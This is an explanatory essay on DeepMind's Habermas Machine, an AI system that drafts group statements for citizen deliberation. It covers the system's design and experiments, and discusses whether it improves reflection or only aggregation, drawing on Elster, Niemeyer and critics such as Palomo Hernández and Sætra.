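# The design of the Habermas Machine, and whether it improves reflection or aggregation

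## What is the Habermas Machine, and what happens in a session?

The Habermas Machine is an AI system that takes a small group's written opinions on a political question and writes a short text that the whole group should be able to endorse. Researchers at Google DeepMind, some of whom also held posts at Oxford, Harvard or Yale, built it and ran sessions with adults living in the UK between January and August 2023. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues reported the results in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, published in *Science* on 18 October 2024.

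The Habermas Machine writes a short text that the researchers call a group statement. They trained the system to maximise endorsement, meaning participants' ratings of how far they personally agree with the statement. A statement can score well because people reconsidered their views before rating it (reflection), or because its wording suits the views they already had (aggregation).

### Purpose and name

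The team had citizens' assemblies in mind, in which organisers bring together randomly selected members of the public to discuss a policy question. France, Canada and Iceland have all held large ones. Assemblies are expensive and time-consuming, only so many people can talk to each other at once, and some talk more than others. Tessler and colleagues add that people in a discussion may adopt extreme positions to gain influence, and that wanting to look good to others, or loyalty to a group, can harden beliefs.

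A mediator that works on written text might avoid some of this. The system wrote its statements within seconds, while human mediators needed several minutes. The team suggests the method could also serve hundreds of people, because newer models can read far more text at once, but they tested it only with groups of up to five.

Several of the same researchers later returned to this aim in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026). They consider it in light of the political scientist James Fishkin's view that equality between citizens, wide participation and careful deliberation conflict with one another. They also say that the original design prioritized combining people's opinions fairly and set aside the quality of the information people brought to the discussion. This matters when judging whether the results show better thinking.

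The team called its goal "common ground", which is looser than it may sound. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, points out that DeepMind researchers first spoke of consensus, in a 2022 paper on a forerunner of the system, and only later of common ground. In the *Science* article, a group has common ground when its members accept a shared pool of information that can be used in later proposals. A participant may therefore endorse a group statement because it sets out the disagreement fairly, without having changed their view of the issue at all.

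The Habermas Machine is named after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher and social theorist. Its designers credit him with the idea that agreement will emerge when rational people deliberate under idealised conditions. Chatterjee (2026), in *Jürgen Habermas saw deliberation as democracy's lifeblood*, an essay on the philosopher's death, explains that in his theory of communicative action, people who talk to one another take it for granted that others can challenge their claims and that reasons can justify them. Participants in a Habermas Machine session don't challenge each other directly, so the name fits the outcome the designers hoped for better than it fits the procedure. Palomo Hernández objects to this lack of direct exchange, arguing that the design confines participation to an individual and private space.

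### A session from the participant's side

A session lasts about an hour. Participants, usually in groups of five, spend roughly 15 minutes on each of three questions. The questions concern British public policy, such as "should we lower the voting age to 16?" The researchers wrote 175 questions, used a language model to generate 10,000 more from those, and kept about 5,500 after checking them for safety, clarity and the likelihood of provoking varied views.

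Before the first round, participants rate their agreement with a position statement for each question, on a seven-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". For the voting age, the statement would say something like the UK should lower it to 16. Participants also rate how important the question is.

1. **Opinion.** Participants have five minutes to write down privately what they think, in 10 to 200 words. The average was 65 words, and most people gave a reason along with their position. One person might write that 16-year-olds can work and pay tax and so deserve a vote; another, that most of them know too little about politics. (These two are illustrations, not quotations from the data.)
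2. **Initial statements.** The system returns several group statements. Participants rate each one twice, once for whether they personally agree with it and once for the quality of its argument regardless of their own opinion. They then rank the statements by how far they agree with them.
3. **Critique.** A voting rule combines the rankings and picks a winner, which goes back to everyone. Each participant privately writes a short comment on it. The opponent of votes at 16 might complain that the text passes over political knowledge too quickly.
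4. **Revised statements.** The system writes new statements from the opinions, the first winner and the critiques. Participants rate and rank these in the same way.
5. **Final choice.** Participants see the initial winner and the revised winner and say which they prefer.
6. **Survey.** They report whether their view changed and, if so, whether it moved closer to the group's opinion or in some other way. They also say whether the final group statement or their own original opinion now expresses their view best.

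Participants rate the position statements and the importance of the questions at the start of the session and again after all three rounds, while they take the survey at the end of each round. This timing affects how to interpret any change of opinion. For example, someone who discussed the voting age first spends about half an hour on other subjects, over two more rounds, before rating it again.

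The researchers told participants that an algorithm had written the statements. Participants received no briefing papers and heard no expert witnesses, which are common in real citizens' assemblies. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the system cannot check facts, keep people on topic or moderate a discussion, so ill-informed opinions may well produce an ill-informed statement.

### Caucus mediation

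Professional mediators call a private meeting of this sort a caucus. In *Caucus*, which the designers cite, Moore (1987) describes it as a confidential meeting between the mediator and one party, often useful for breaking a deadlock. The mediator separates the parties and restricts communication between them to improve the chance of a settlement. In the Habermas Machine's version, each participant communicates only with the system, never with the other participants.

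Some evidence suggests that people behave differently in a caucus. In *The Role of Caucusing in Community Mediation*, two observers coded what mediators and disputants did in 51 hearings at a dispute settlement centre in western New York. Disputants showed less direct hostility, gave more information and proposed more new alternatives in private sessions than in joint ones. But they were in an active dispute and sat with a human mediator, whereas the Habermas Machine's participants are strangers typing about issues such as the voting age, and have less hostility to suppress.

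The designers' own reasons for keeping participants apart have more to do with candour and equality. Tessler, Evans and colleagues argue that people who never meet are free of the pressure to say the acceptable thing, and that their views can stay anonymous. Everyone gets the same time and word limit, so a confident talker cannot dominate, though a confident writer may still have an advantage. The written format also suits a language model, which can process short texts far more easily than it can run a live conversation among five people.

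The same researchers say this format mostly cannot build trust, empathy and reciprocity between participants, as face-to-face discussion can. Mediators disagree about caucusing, which means meeting each party privately. The Harvard Program on Negotiation's *Shuttle Diplomacy in Mediation* reports the complaint that private meetings give the mediator too much influence and deprive the parties of the mutual understanding that joint sessions promote. It also reports mediator David Hoffman's view that caucusing is indispensable in the hardest cases. It recommends moving between private and joint sessions as the situation requires, which the Habermas Machine cannot do because it has no joint sessions.

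A human mediator in caucus also asks questions. The Harvard page describes a dispute between departments of one company, in which the mediator Stephen Goldberg met people separately and learned that the engineers cared much less about some features of a proposed technology than about others. He could then try out trades in private before the group met. The Habermas Machine never asks participants what concerns underlie their opinions or what they would give up. It works from one paragraph of opinion from each person and, later, one paragraph of critique. Participants do not read each other's paragraphs, so they can learn one another's reasons only through the group statements.

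### The parts and how they connect

A *language model* is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next word. It writes by predicting one word after another. Developers call a model "pretrained" when it has been trained only to continue text. *Fine-tuning* trains it further on a smaller set of examples so that it does one job well.

The team fine-tuned two versions of Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model. The larger version, with 70 billion parameters, is the generative model, which takes the question and the participants' opinions and writes candidate group statements. The smaller version, with 1.4 billion parameters, is a *reward model*, which gives a text a score for how much a person would like it. This score is personalized because the model also takes in what a particular participant wrote, so the same candidate can score high for the supporter of votes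 at 16 and low for the opponent. The team trained both models on data from earlier sessions, using statements that participants rated highly for the generative model and participants' rankings for the reward model.

The last part is a *voting rule*, a procedure that turns several people's rankings into one winner. The system uses the Schulze method, which compares drafts in pairs and prevents near-identical ones from splitting the vote.

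The generative model writes 16 candidate statements based on the five opinions on the voting age. The reward model then scores every candidate for every participant, which makes 80 scores for a group of five. The system turns those scores into a predicted ranking for each participant, and the Schulze method picks a winner from the five rankings. The designers call this a simulated election because no participant has seen the candidates yet. The system repeats the whole procedure several times and shows the group the winner of each run.

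Participants then rank the statements on their screens, and the system again uses the Schulze method to choose a winner. The winning statement has therefore been selected twice, first using predicted rankings and then using real ones. After participants write their critiques, the system repeats the procedure with the critiques and the first winning statement added to the models' input.

### The seven evaluation experiments

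The team trained the system on data from 2,473 participants and then evaluated it in seven experiments. They preregistered the sample sizes, the rules for excluding data and the main analyses. In three of the experiments, the main task cohorts, participants went through the full procedure described above.

| Experiment | What it varied or tested | Sample | Critique round? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main task cohorts 1, 2 and 3 | Versions of the system with and without particular components; topics absent from its training | 1,692 people in 349 groups, all three together | Yes |
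| Critique exclusion | Revised statements from a system that had read the critiques, against statements from one that had not | 245 people in 50 groups | Yes |
| Opinion exposure | Participants rated each other's opinions in place of group statements | 372 people in 75 groups | No |
| Human mediator | The system's statement against one by a group member in the role of mediator | 439 people in 75 groups; 155 outside raters | No |
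| Virtual citizens' assembly | A demographically representative UK sample, with every group discussing the same nine questions | 200 people | Yes |

The overall totals in the *Science* article are less clear. It reports a total of 5,734 participants, but its figures for training (2,473) and evaluation (2,673) add up to only 5,146, and the samples in the table add up to 2,948 even without the outside raters. The sample sizes reported with each experiment are safer to use.

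The two experiments without a critique round are also the two that compare the system with something else. In the human mediator experiment, one randomly chosen member of each six-person group was trained to write group statements and could earn a bonus for each one the group preferred. Participants saw one statement from that person and one from the system, and the round ended there, so the comparison covers only first statements. In the opinion exposure experiment, people read the views of the others in their group but had no group statement to judge or critique to write. Their sessions therefore differ from those of the main task cohorts in at least two ways, which makes it harder to attribute a difference in outcome to the group statement alone.

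## What would count as better reflection rather than better aggregation?

Suppose a session ends with all five members of a group agreeing with a text about the voting age. Someone who calls this a success could mean that the text did a better job of capturing the views people already held, which is better aggregation. They could also mean that people's views, or their reasons for holding them, improved, which is better reflection. Both can be true of the same session, and both would be worth having, but they need different evidence.

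The claim of better aggregation is easier to check than the claim of better reflection. A researcher can hold people's views fixed, offer them two texts and see which they prefer. The human mediator experiment came close to this, and Tessler and colleagues report that participants preferred the system's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time. That result would stand even if nobody had changed their mind. To show better reflection, researchers need evidence of what people thought before and afterwards, and of what caused any change.

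### Elster's market and forum

Elster (1986), in *The Market and the Forum*, contrasts politics as the aggregation of given preferences with politics as the transformation of preferences through rational discussion. His example of aggregation is social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine many people's rankings into one. The theory starts from a fixed set of people and options, and assumes that preferences do not change during the political process. The aim is to find a collective ranking that meets certain conditions, such as that everyone counts equally, nobody dictates the result, and nobody gains by lying about what they want. The Habermas Machine's simulated election belongs to this tradition, since its voting rule takes the predicted rankings as given.

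Elster has two objections to stopping there. People may misstate their preferences because some voting methods reward it, and even their real preferences may be a poor basis for a collective choice. He illustrates the second objection with the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. A count of preferences would show no loss if the fox went without grapes, because he doesn't want them, even though he stopped wanting them only because he expected to go without.

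For Elster, a preference is autonomous if irrelevant causes did not shape it. He admits that he can't define autonomy more positively, so he lists some irrelevant causes: adapting to what is possible, conformity, sticking to what one has always done, and wanting to be different for its own sake. By conformity he means a desire that comes from a drive to be like other people. He says that desires produced by conformity can be morally admirable and still lack autonomy. So a participant can arrive at a sensible position for a bad reason, and movement towards the group is weak evidence of better reflection unless we know what caused it.

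Elster then sets out what he calls a somewhat stylised version of Habermas, in which public debate changes what people want. The first premise is that some arguments can't be made in public, because nobody can seriously tell an assembly to adopt a policy just because it serves their own interests. The second is psychological. People who keep arguing in terms of the common good will eventually come to care about it. Elster adds that people must change their minds because of the reasons offered. If they simply bring their opinions into line with what they have already said, to spare themselves discomfort, their new preferences aren't autonomous either.

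The premise about public argument barely applies to a Habermas Machine session, where participants write alone and can be as self-interested as they like. A purely selfish paragraph might not appear in a statement that five people are supposed to endorse, but leaving it out would not change the person who wrote it.

### Reflection without conversation

There is some evidence that people can reflect without a live argument, so the Habermas Machine can't be ruled out just because its participants never speak to one another. Goodin and Niemeyer (2003), in *When Does Deliberation Begin?*, studied a citizens' jury on an Australian environmental issue and found that jurors' attitudes changed more during the information phase than during the formal discussion. They describe much of what happened in that first phase as "deliberation within", meaning that jurors were thinking the issue through privately.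 Goodin (2003) applied this idea to mass democracy, proposing that since millions of people can't hold one conversation, each of them could imagine the positions of others and carry on part of the argument internally.

This only slightly strengthens the case for a system in which people read and write alone. The evidence comes from one jury, and a large change in attitudes is not necessarily an improvement. The jurors also had an information phase, whereas the Habermas Machine's participants had only what other members of their group happened to write, as reworked by a language model.

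The argumentative theory of reasoning, which Hugo Mercier developed with Dan Sperber, supports the opposite view. Landemore and Mercier use it in *Talking it out with others vs. deliberation within*, and Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues (2023) rely on it and summarise it in *How Deliberation Happens*. The theory holds that people evolved to reason in order to convince others and, where appropriate, to be convinced by them. Alone, they tend to look for support for what they already think. In a group they have to find reasons that will persuade someone else, which corrects some of the bias.

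If that is right, private sessions lack the step that corrects people's reasoning. A group statement can present a reader with an opposing reason, but nobody is there to object if the reader dismisses it with a poor excuse.

### Four tests

Taken together, this literature suggests four things that a claim of better reflection has to show.

1. **Change.** The person's own view, or their reasons for it, must differ from before. Agreeing with the group statement isn't enough, because people can accept a text as a fair account while thinking exactly what they thought at the start. Reasons count as well as positions. Someone who opposed votes at 16 out of habit, and now opposes it because of an argument they have weighed, has reflected, even though their answer on a seven-point scale is the same.
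2. **Cause.** Reasons or information must have produced the change. Conformity doesn't count, and neither does clever wording, if the same content in plainer words would have moved nobody. Niemeyer and colleagues warn that opinion change on its own is a weak sign of good deliberation, because groups can polarise without any real weighing of arguments. To separate the causes, a researcher could show some participants the reasons with no hint of how many people held them, and show others the headcount with no reasons.
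3. **Duration.** The change must outlast the session. A person who rates a question shortly after reading several texts about it may be reporting what they have just read. The Habermas Machine's participants gave their second rating at the end of the same session, so their ratings can't settle this. A follow-up some weeks later could, as long as it also recorded why people had moved, since someone may change their mind again for a good reason.
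4. **Improvement.** The new view, or the new reasons, must be better on an independent measure. Candidates include knowledge of the relevant facts, consistency between a person's beliefs and the policies they prefer, and the ability to state the other side's reasons fairly. Endorsement can't serve, because DeepMind trained the system to raise it. Agreement within the group can't serve either, because a group can agree on a mistake.

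A view can pass the tests of change, cause and duration and still be worse than the one it replaced. For example, a group statement might repeat a participant's false claim about turnout among young voters. Another participant believes the claim, changes her mind because of it, and still holds the new view a month later, even though it rests on a false belief. This could easily happen, since the system can't check facts.

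The improvement test is also the most awkward to apply, because somebody has to decide what "better" means. This is manageable for facts but much harder for values. A researcher who scored people as improved whenever they moved towards the researcher's own politics would be measuring persuasion. Consistency and how well people understand opposing reasons are attractive measures partly because people on either side can do well on them.

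### Three invented cases

Take an imaginary group of five in which three members oppose votes at 16 and two support it.

In one session, the first group statement seems to reject lowering the voting age, and both supporters rate it "disagree". A revised statement says that the group wants young people to have more influence but is divided on whether the vote is the right way to do that. All five participants rate this one "agree". When asked about the voting age itself, each gives the same answer as before, for the same reasons, so there is no reflection to test for. The revised statement is still good aggregation, and a council that wanted to know where its residents stood would learn more from it than from the first.

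In another session, one of the two supporters reads several statements and gathers that most of the group is against him. He moves from "somewhat agree" to "somewhat disagree". When a researcher asks why, he says that the others seemed fairly sure. This looks like conformity, although other people's opinions can also be evidence. If three strangers have thought about a question and reached the opposite answer, a modest person could reasonably suspect that he has missed something. But this supporter can't say what he has missed. His reasons are no better, and he would score the same as before on a measure of knowledge or of grasp of opposing reasons.

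In a third session, one of the opponents reads that most 16-year-olds are still at school, where teachers could help them register and vote, while many 18-year-olds have just moved away from home. Until then, she had considered only whether teenagers know enough about politics. She now supports lowering the voting age. A month later she still does, and she can explain both the point about schools and the objection about knowledge in terms that an opponent would accept. Her change of mind passes all four tests. If she had taken the point seriously and stayed opposed, with better reasons than before, that would also count as reflection.

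Group agreement, as the *Science* article measures it, shows how a group divides but not how well its members have thought. It is the absolute difference between the shares of the group on each side. In both cases the group starts at three against two, or 60% against 40%, so group agreement is 20 percentage points. When the supporter drifts to the majority, the split becomes four against one and group agreement rises to 60. When the opponent sees the point about schools, the split becomes two against three and group agreement stays at 20. If the person with the insight had instead moved from the minority to the majority, group agreement would have risen to 60, the same as for the drift.

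### Existing measures of deliberative quality

Researchers on deliberation have built measures that come closer to what the improvement test needs. The widely used Discourse Quality Index, which Steenbergen and colleagues introduced in 2003, judges deliberation by its procedure, such as whether speakers justify their positions and show respect. Niemeyer and colleagues object that a discussion can score well without the participants weighing the relevant considerations. They add that the index measures these procedural qualities mostly person by person and then adds them up for the group.

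Parts of the Discourse Quality Index would carry over to the Habermas Machine. Coders could read the opinions and critiques and record how well people justified what they wrote. Respect for other participants' arguments would be difficult to code, because participants answer only the group statement. A well-justified paragraph at the start of a session shows what the person brought to it, so to find an effect of the session, coders would have to compare that paragraph with something the same person wrote afterwards.

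Niemeyer and colleagues instead propose a measure of outcomes, the Deliberative Reason Index. It is based on the idea that when a group shares an understanding of an issue, the more similarly two members see the issue, the more similar the policies they should want. They call this intersubjective consistency.

To measure it, researchers first ask each participant to arrange about 20 to 40 statements about the issue, covering facts, values and beliefs, on a scale from "most agree" to "most disagree". Participants then rank the policy options, usually fewer than ten. One of the forums was a citizens' jury on the Bloomfield Track, a road through the Daintree rainforest in Queensland. The statements included claims that erosion from the track was damaging the coral reefs below and that the track's most important use was tourism. The five options ranged from upgrading the track into a bitumen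 road to closing it and rehabilitating the land.

For every pair of participants, the researchers calculate one correlation between their arrangements of the statements and another between their rankings of the options. A correlation of 1 means that two people gave the same order, and −1 that they gave opposite orders. The score depends on how well the two correlations match across all the pairs. For example, two jurors with a hypothetical correlation of 0.7 on both the statements and the options would be consistent. Two jurors with −0.4 on both would also be consistent, because they disagree about the issue and about what to do to the same degree. A pair with 0.7 on the statements and −0.2 on the options would be inconsistent, because they see the issue in much the same way but want different things, and their stated considerations don't explain why.

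Disagreement therefore does not lower a group's score on this index, so the index measures something very different from group agreement. Niemeyer and colleagues applied it to 19 deliberative forums and found that the score rose in the vast majority of them. Group building, in which participants first establish norms for dealing with one another, made the biggest difference. The Habermas Machine has no such stage, and it is hard to see how it could have one while keeping its participants apart.

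The index is a limited test of improvement. Niemeyer and colleagues designed it to exclude judgement about the substance of a group's conclusions, so a group that shares a coherent but false picture of an issue could score well. They argue that conformity should not produce a higher score, but with the Habermas Machine everyone reads the same few texts, each of which links certain reasons to certain conclusions. Participants might copy those links and become more consistent with one another without having thought much about the issue. A study would do better to combine the index with a test of knowledge and a delayed follow-up.

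Participants' ratings in the *Science* experiments can't show any of this, because a single agreement rating for each question records where a person stands but not which considerations the person connects to that position. Tessler and colleagues cite both measures in their 2026 paper, one as an example of judging deliberation by its process and the other by its outcome.

### An objection: reflection can make aggregation work better

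John Dryzek, one of the researchers behind the Deliberative Reason Index, and the philosopher Christian List have argued that deliberation and voting are less opposed than they seem, because deliberation can give people's preferences a structure that makes voting work better. If so, asking whether a system improved one or the other may seem artificial.

A small example shows how this works. Three people rank three possible voting ages.

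| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 16 | 17 | 18 |
| Ben | 17 | 18 | 16 |
| Carl | 18 | 16 | 17 |

Ann and Carl prefer 16 to 17, Ann and Ben prefer 17 to 18, and Ben and Carl prefer 18 to 16. Every option loses to another by two votes to one, so majority voting gives no winner.

Carl's ranking is the unusual one, because he wants 18 but would take 16 over 17. Suppose the three talk and come to see the question as one of how young is too young. Carl still wants 18, but he now puts 17 second and 16 last. Ben and Carl prefer 17 to 16, and Ann and Ben prefer 17 to 18, so 17 beats both alternatives. The discussion produced a winner without changing anyone's first choice, because it gave them a common way of ordering the options. Theorists call such preferences single-peaked, because each person's support falls away on either side of a favourite.

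Elster leaves room for the same thing. In his account of Habermas, discussion could replace raw preferences with informed ones that take other people into account, and these could then be put to a vote. The vote becomes unnecessary only in the more ambitious version, where discussion leads everyone to the same conclusion. In *Rational Choice, Deliberative Democracy, And Preference Transformation*, Landwehr argues that rational choice theory pays too little attention to how people form and revise their preferences, while deliberative theory tends to treat preferences as beliefs and neglects people's stable interests. A landlord and a tenant may understand each other perfectly and still want different rent laws, so there will usually be something left to aggregate however much people reflect.

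The objection is right that better reflection and better aggregation are sometimes the same event. Carl's new ranking is a change in his view and also the reason the vote now works. But the two improvements still need separate evidence. Carl reflected if he reordered his options because he saw what they had in common. If he reordered them because Ann and Ben seemed to expect it, the vote works equally well even though he didn't reflect. A clear winner or a widely endorsed statement is compatible with either explanation.

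### Whether the procedure is deliberation in Habermas's sense

Several critics think the Habermas Machine's design makes it fall short before any of these tests begin. Palomo Hernández makes the most detailed version of this case. He argues that deliberative democracy has to give people room to think about what their preferences should be, whereas the Habermas Machine treats preferences as formed outside the process and then searches for the text that best satisfies them. He grants that participants might be prompted to reflect individually, but denies that this reflection would come from a public exchange in which people give reasons and answer each other's.

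He also thinks that the designers misread Habermas on agreement, and points to a 2022 article in which Habermas calls consensus "unattainable". On this reading, people who argue in good faith have to be open to reaching agreement, since otherwise they would only be trying to impose their position, which Habermas calls strategic rather than communicative action. Openness to agreement is a condition of the discussion, but a discussion that ends without agreement can still be worthwhile. Any result and the rules of the procedure also remain open to challenge. The designers' version is closer to the stylised Habermas that Elster presented in 1986, for whom unanimous agreement is the goal of politics.

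Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, is more sympathetic and accepts that AI can benefit deliberation, but raises concerns about what kind of agreement a consensus generator produces, how morally inclusive it is, and what it means for people's practical autonomy. Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, reads Volpe as arguing that people lose autonomy when they can't contest how a system represents their views. In Zaghouani's reading, this group of critics agrees that endorsement alone is an inadequate measure of deliberative quality. The critique round lets participants object to the winning statement, but they can't see how the system used their own paragraph.

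Henrik Skaug Sætra, a researcher in the ethics of technology, goes further in *Computation and Deliberation*, a BLOG@CACM commentary for the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*. He imagines people shut in separate pods, making policy through the machine, and says this can't reasonably be called deliberation. He thinks much of the value of deliberation comes from the friction the system removes, because disagreement and emotion help people see what others care about. He also asks whether participants came away understanding opposing views better, or whether the AI had only found them a linguistic compromise. This is close to the difference between reflection and aggregation, and he notes that the study did not measure how participants' attitudes to one another changed. He adds that people who take a machine's text to be neutral may examine it less critically. If so, some of them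 might change their minds out of deference, which would fail the test of cause.

These arguments are stronger against the claim that the Habermas Machine hosts deliberation than against the claim that its participants reflected. If deliberation means that people answer each other's reasons, the machine doesn't host it, whatever the results. Palomo Hernández says that a change of position can't be explained by an exchange between peers and must come from the machine imposing a potential agreement. The design does rule out an exchange between peers, but the change need not have been imposed, because group statements can contain reasons that other participants wrote, and a reader may be persuaded by them. Goodin and Niemeyer's jurors show that people can change their attitudes a good deal outside formal discussion.

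### The designers' replies

Tessler and colleagues anticipated the complaint about consensus. They wrote that a group statement can reflect a wide range of opinions, and that people may endorse it as a form of "settled disagreement" because they think the process was fair. In 2026, Tessler and colleagues added that common ground can consist of propositions that people accept for the purposes of a conversation without personally believing them. It can also be a clear account of where the group agrees and where it is divided, which then serves as the agenda for the next discussion.

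This is a fair answer to Palomo Hernández's claim that the system has failed unless it produces agreement. But it is slightly at odds with the question participants answered, which was whether they personally agreed with the statement. It also makes better reflection harder to claim, because if we accept it, high endorsement is no sign that people reconsidered anything.

The designers defend the lack of direct contact by saying that privacy protects people from social pressure. According to the 2026 paper, participants in the original study almost never reported feeling unwanted pressure to adopt a particular view and frequently reported learning about the issue and about other people's viewpoints. Privacy does remove one route to conformity, but people can drift towards a majority without feeling pushed, and the group statements may still reveal where the majority is. The reports of learning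 are more promising as evidence of reflection, although they are people's own impressions, and nobody tested what they had learned. Candour mostly helps aggregation. If people write what they really think, the system has truer views to combine. This addresses Elster's worry about insincere preferences but not his worry about the preferences themselves.

The designers also say that the tool belongs inside a larger process. In the *Science* article they recommend selecting participants carefully so that a balanced range of people takes part, and they point to expert testimony as a safeguard that other deliberative processes use. The 2026 paper describes the system's outputs as proposals that people can criticise, refine, approve or reject, and says that the system is not meant to produce binding policy. This answers much of the criticism that Habermas would want results to stay open to challenge.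 It also makes reflection depend partly on the experts, the briefing materials and any discussion before or after. A study of the whole process would have to show which part improved people's thinking. The team's own virtual citizens' assembly can't show this, because it had no fact-finding or expert testimony.

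## How are the candidate statements drafted?

Participants learn one another's reasons only through the group statements, so drafting matters for reflection as well as aggregation. If no candidate statement mentions that 16-year-olds are easier to register while they are still at school, the winning statement can't mention it either.

### What the generative model reads and writes

The generative model, the 70-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, drafts statements by continuing a text called the prompt. For the first statements, the prompt contains the question and every participant's opinion. After the critique round, it also contains the winning first statement and the critiques.

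The system writes each draft one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The model gives each possible next token a probability, and the system picks one at random according to those probabilities, repeating this until the text is complete. Because the choice is random, the same prompt produces a different text each time. The system samples 16 texts this way to use as the candidate statements.

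The 16 drafts may all propose similar things, because they come from one model and one set of opinions. Tessler and colleagues describe no step that makes the drafts cover different positions. On the voting age, for example, all 16 could be versions of "keep it at 18 but teach more politics in schools".

The team fine-tuned the model on group statements from earlier sessions that participants had rated as high in quality. The data covered 578 groups, with 2,473 participants and 1,630 questions. Each example used a group's opinions, and sometimes its critiques, as the input and a well-rated statement as the target output. The researchers also sorted the questions into 105 topics and kept 12 out of the training data to test the system later on new subjects.

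Participants rated the quality of each statement separately from how much they agreed with it, so fine-tuning trained the model to write group statements that people consider well made, not statements that a particular group will agree with.

### The 2022 predecessor

Much of this method comes from an earlier DeepMind system for writing "consensus statements", which Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues describe in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022). They had no collection of good statements to train the model on, so they had it generate its own training data and asked people to sort the good statements from the bad.

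The researchers started with Chinchilla without fine-tuning it, first giving it only instructions and then adding a few worked examples. Groups of UK participants wrote opinions on questions such as whether to lower the speed limit. The model drafted statements from these opinions, and participants rated the statements from 1 to 7 for quality and for agreement. The researchers fine-tuned the model on the statements with an average quality rating of 6 or more, and used the agreement ratings to train a reward model. They then repeated the process with the improved models and new participants. They completed this cycle twice, with training data from 1,524 people.

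The Habermas Machine's developers ignored agreement when choosing which statements to train on, because they wanted the drafts to keep a variety of stances. They thought fine-tuning on statements by expert human writers could work, but decided against it because earlier research on summarisation suggested that a model trained on human examples also learns to imitate the poor ones.

In the evaluation, groups preferred the finished system's statements to those of an unmodified Chinchilla more than 70% of the time, and most of that gain came from fine-tuning rather than from the selection step. In 41% of the rounds where a group started out divided over the policy, the system wrote a statement that every member at least somewhat agreed with. That is a good result for aggregation, whether or not anyone changed their view of the policy.

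A second evaluation compared the system's statements with the opinions that other members of the group had written. Participants' average rating of the statements was higher than their average rating of the opinions 78% of the time. When Bakker and colleagues compared each participant's favourite statement with the same person's favourite opinion, the statement was rated higher 65% of the time, or about 60% on topics absent from the training. But people wrote those opinions to express their own views rather than to speak for the group, so it is not surprising that statements written to win agreement were rated higher.

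### Whether a draft depends on what each person wrote

A model could score well in these tests by writing sensible, moderate paragraphs that most people in Britain would accept, without relying much on what the participants wrote. Bakker and colleagues checked for this by leaving out some people's opinions. In groups of five, the model sometimes received only three or four, and all five members rated the result without knowing whose were missing.

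The people whose opinions the researchers had left out agreed with the statements less than the others did, by 0.47 points on the seven-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.73). The two groups rated the statements' quality about the same, with a gap of 0.10 points and a confidence interval that included zero.

This is good evidence that the output depends on individual input, though half a point is not a large effect. It doesn't show that the model used people's reasons. Suppose the model drafts a statement on the voting age without seeing one supporter's paragraph, which says that 16-year-olds pay tax. She may like the result less because it leans towards the opponents, rather than because her point about tax is missing. A better test would keep her position fixed, change the reason she gives for it, and see whether the drafts change.

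The system also used predicted agreement to select the statements it showed from a larger batch, so some of the gap may come from selection rather than drafting. This result is for the 2022 system. The nearest equivalent for the Habermas Machine is the critique exclusion experiment, which withheld people's critiques but not their opinions.

Bakker and colleagues say they don't know exactly why people preferred the statements. They suggest that participants may use "quality" as a stand-in for agreement. They warn that, if so, people who write confidently may have more influence over the text than others. The same concern applies to the Habermas Machine, whose generative model also learned from quality ratings.

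### Comparison with human mediators

The human mediator experiment in the *Science* article compared the machine with a fairer opponent, a trained group member who was trying to write for the group. Bonuses for winning statements could add about half to that person's base pay. Each of the 75 groups went through four rounds without critiques.

Participants preferred the system's statements to those of an amateur with some training and a financial incentive, by a small but real margin of 56% to 44%. They also endorsed the system's statements more strongly and rated them higher for quality. In an exploratory analysis, participants' views converged in a similar way in the rounds that the amateur won.

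Length may explain part of the system's advantage. The system's statements averaged 126 words and the mediators' 105, even though the researchers had refined their methods over several pilot tests to encourage longer human statements. Length affected participants' rankings, endorsement and quality ratings. Participants still endorsed the system's statements more after the researchers controlled for length, but the researchers report this check only for endorsement. Length may therefore explain some of the 56% and some of the advantage in quality.

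The team also asked 155 outside raters to judge the statements on nine qualities. The raters found the system's statements clearer and more informative, less illogical, better at capturing the majority's view, and less likely to express the writer's own opinion. They showed no reliable difference in how they rated the statements for summarising the opinions fairly, including the minority view or seeming polarising. The article's opening summary nevertheless lists "perceived fairness" among the qualities that outside judges rated higher. The result for clarity and information is strong (p = 0.001). The other p-values lie between 0.02 and 0.04, and with nine qualities tested, one such result could easily be chance.

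Participants' preference for the system's statements also doesn't show how good the generative model's typical draft was, because the experiment compared a human mediator with drafting and selection combined. The mediator submitted a single draft, while the system's had already won a simulated election against 15 others. A human mediator who could write 16 drafts and consult good predictions of everyone's reactions might have done better.

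### The objection that the model controls the menu

Political scientists have long known that whoever decides the options in a vote has power over the result, even when the vote is fair. Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, argue that the Habermas Machine gives this power to the language model. Its voting rule treats participants equally, but applies only after the drafts are written. It remains hidden how the model weighs competing opinions as it writes and which points it emphasizes.

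In one case from the Habermas Machine's published data, five participants answered the question "Are we living in a golden age of democracy?" Two said yes, two said no, and one thought most Western countries were doing comparatively well. The group statement recalled the hopes that followed the Second World War and the fall of the Iron Curtain, then warned that democracy was in danger. It ended with a complaint about the loud voices of minority groups, close to what one of the five had written. None of the opinions mentions the war or the Iron Curtain, although a critique might have. The participants had a vote, but they didn't choose this framing or ask for the statement to end with one person's complaint.

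The critique round gives participants some protection, since they can object to a framing or ask for a missing option. But how their critiques are handled depends on the same model. Generating more drafts helps only if the new ones differ in substance.

### Building fairness in word by word

Blair and Larson propose applying a fairness rule at each word as the text is written. They represent each participant with a language model prompted with that person's opinion. A separate base model generates a few likely next words, and each participant's model assigns every word a probability, which they use as a measure of how well the word suits that person.

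In an invented example, one person supports votes at 16, another opposes them, and the text so far is "We think the voting age should".

| Next word | Probability for the supporter | Probability for the opponent | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| fall | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| stay | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| be | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

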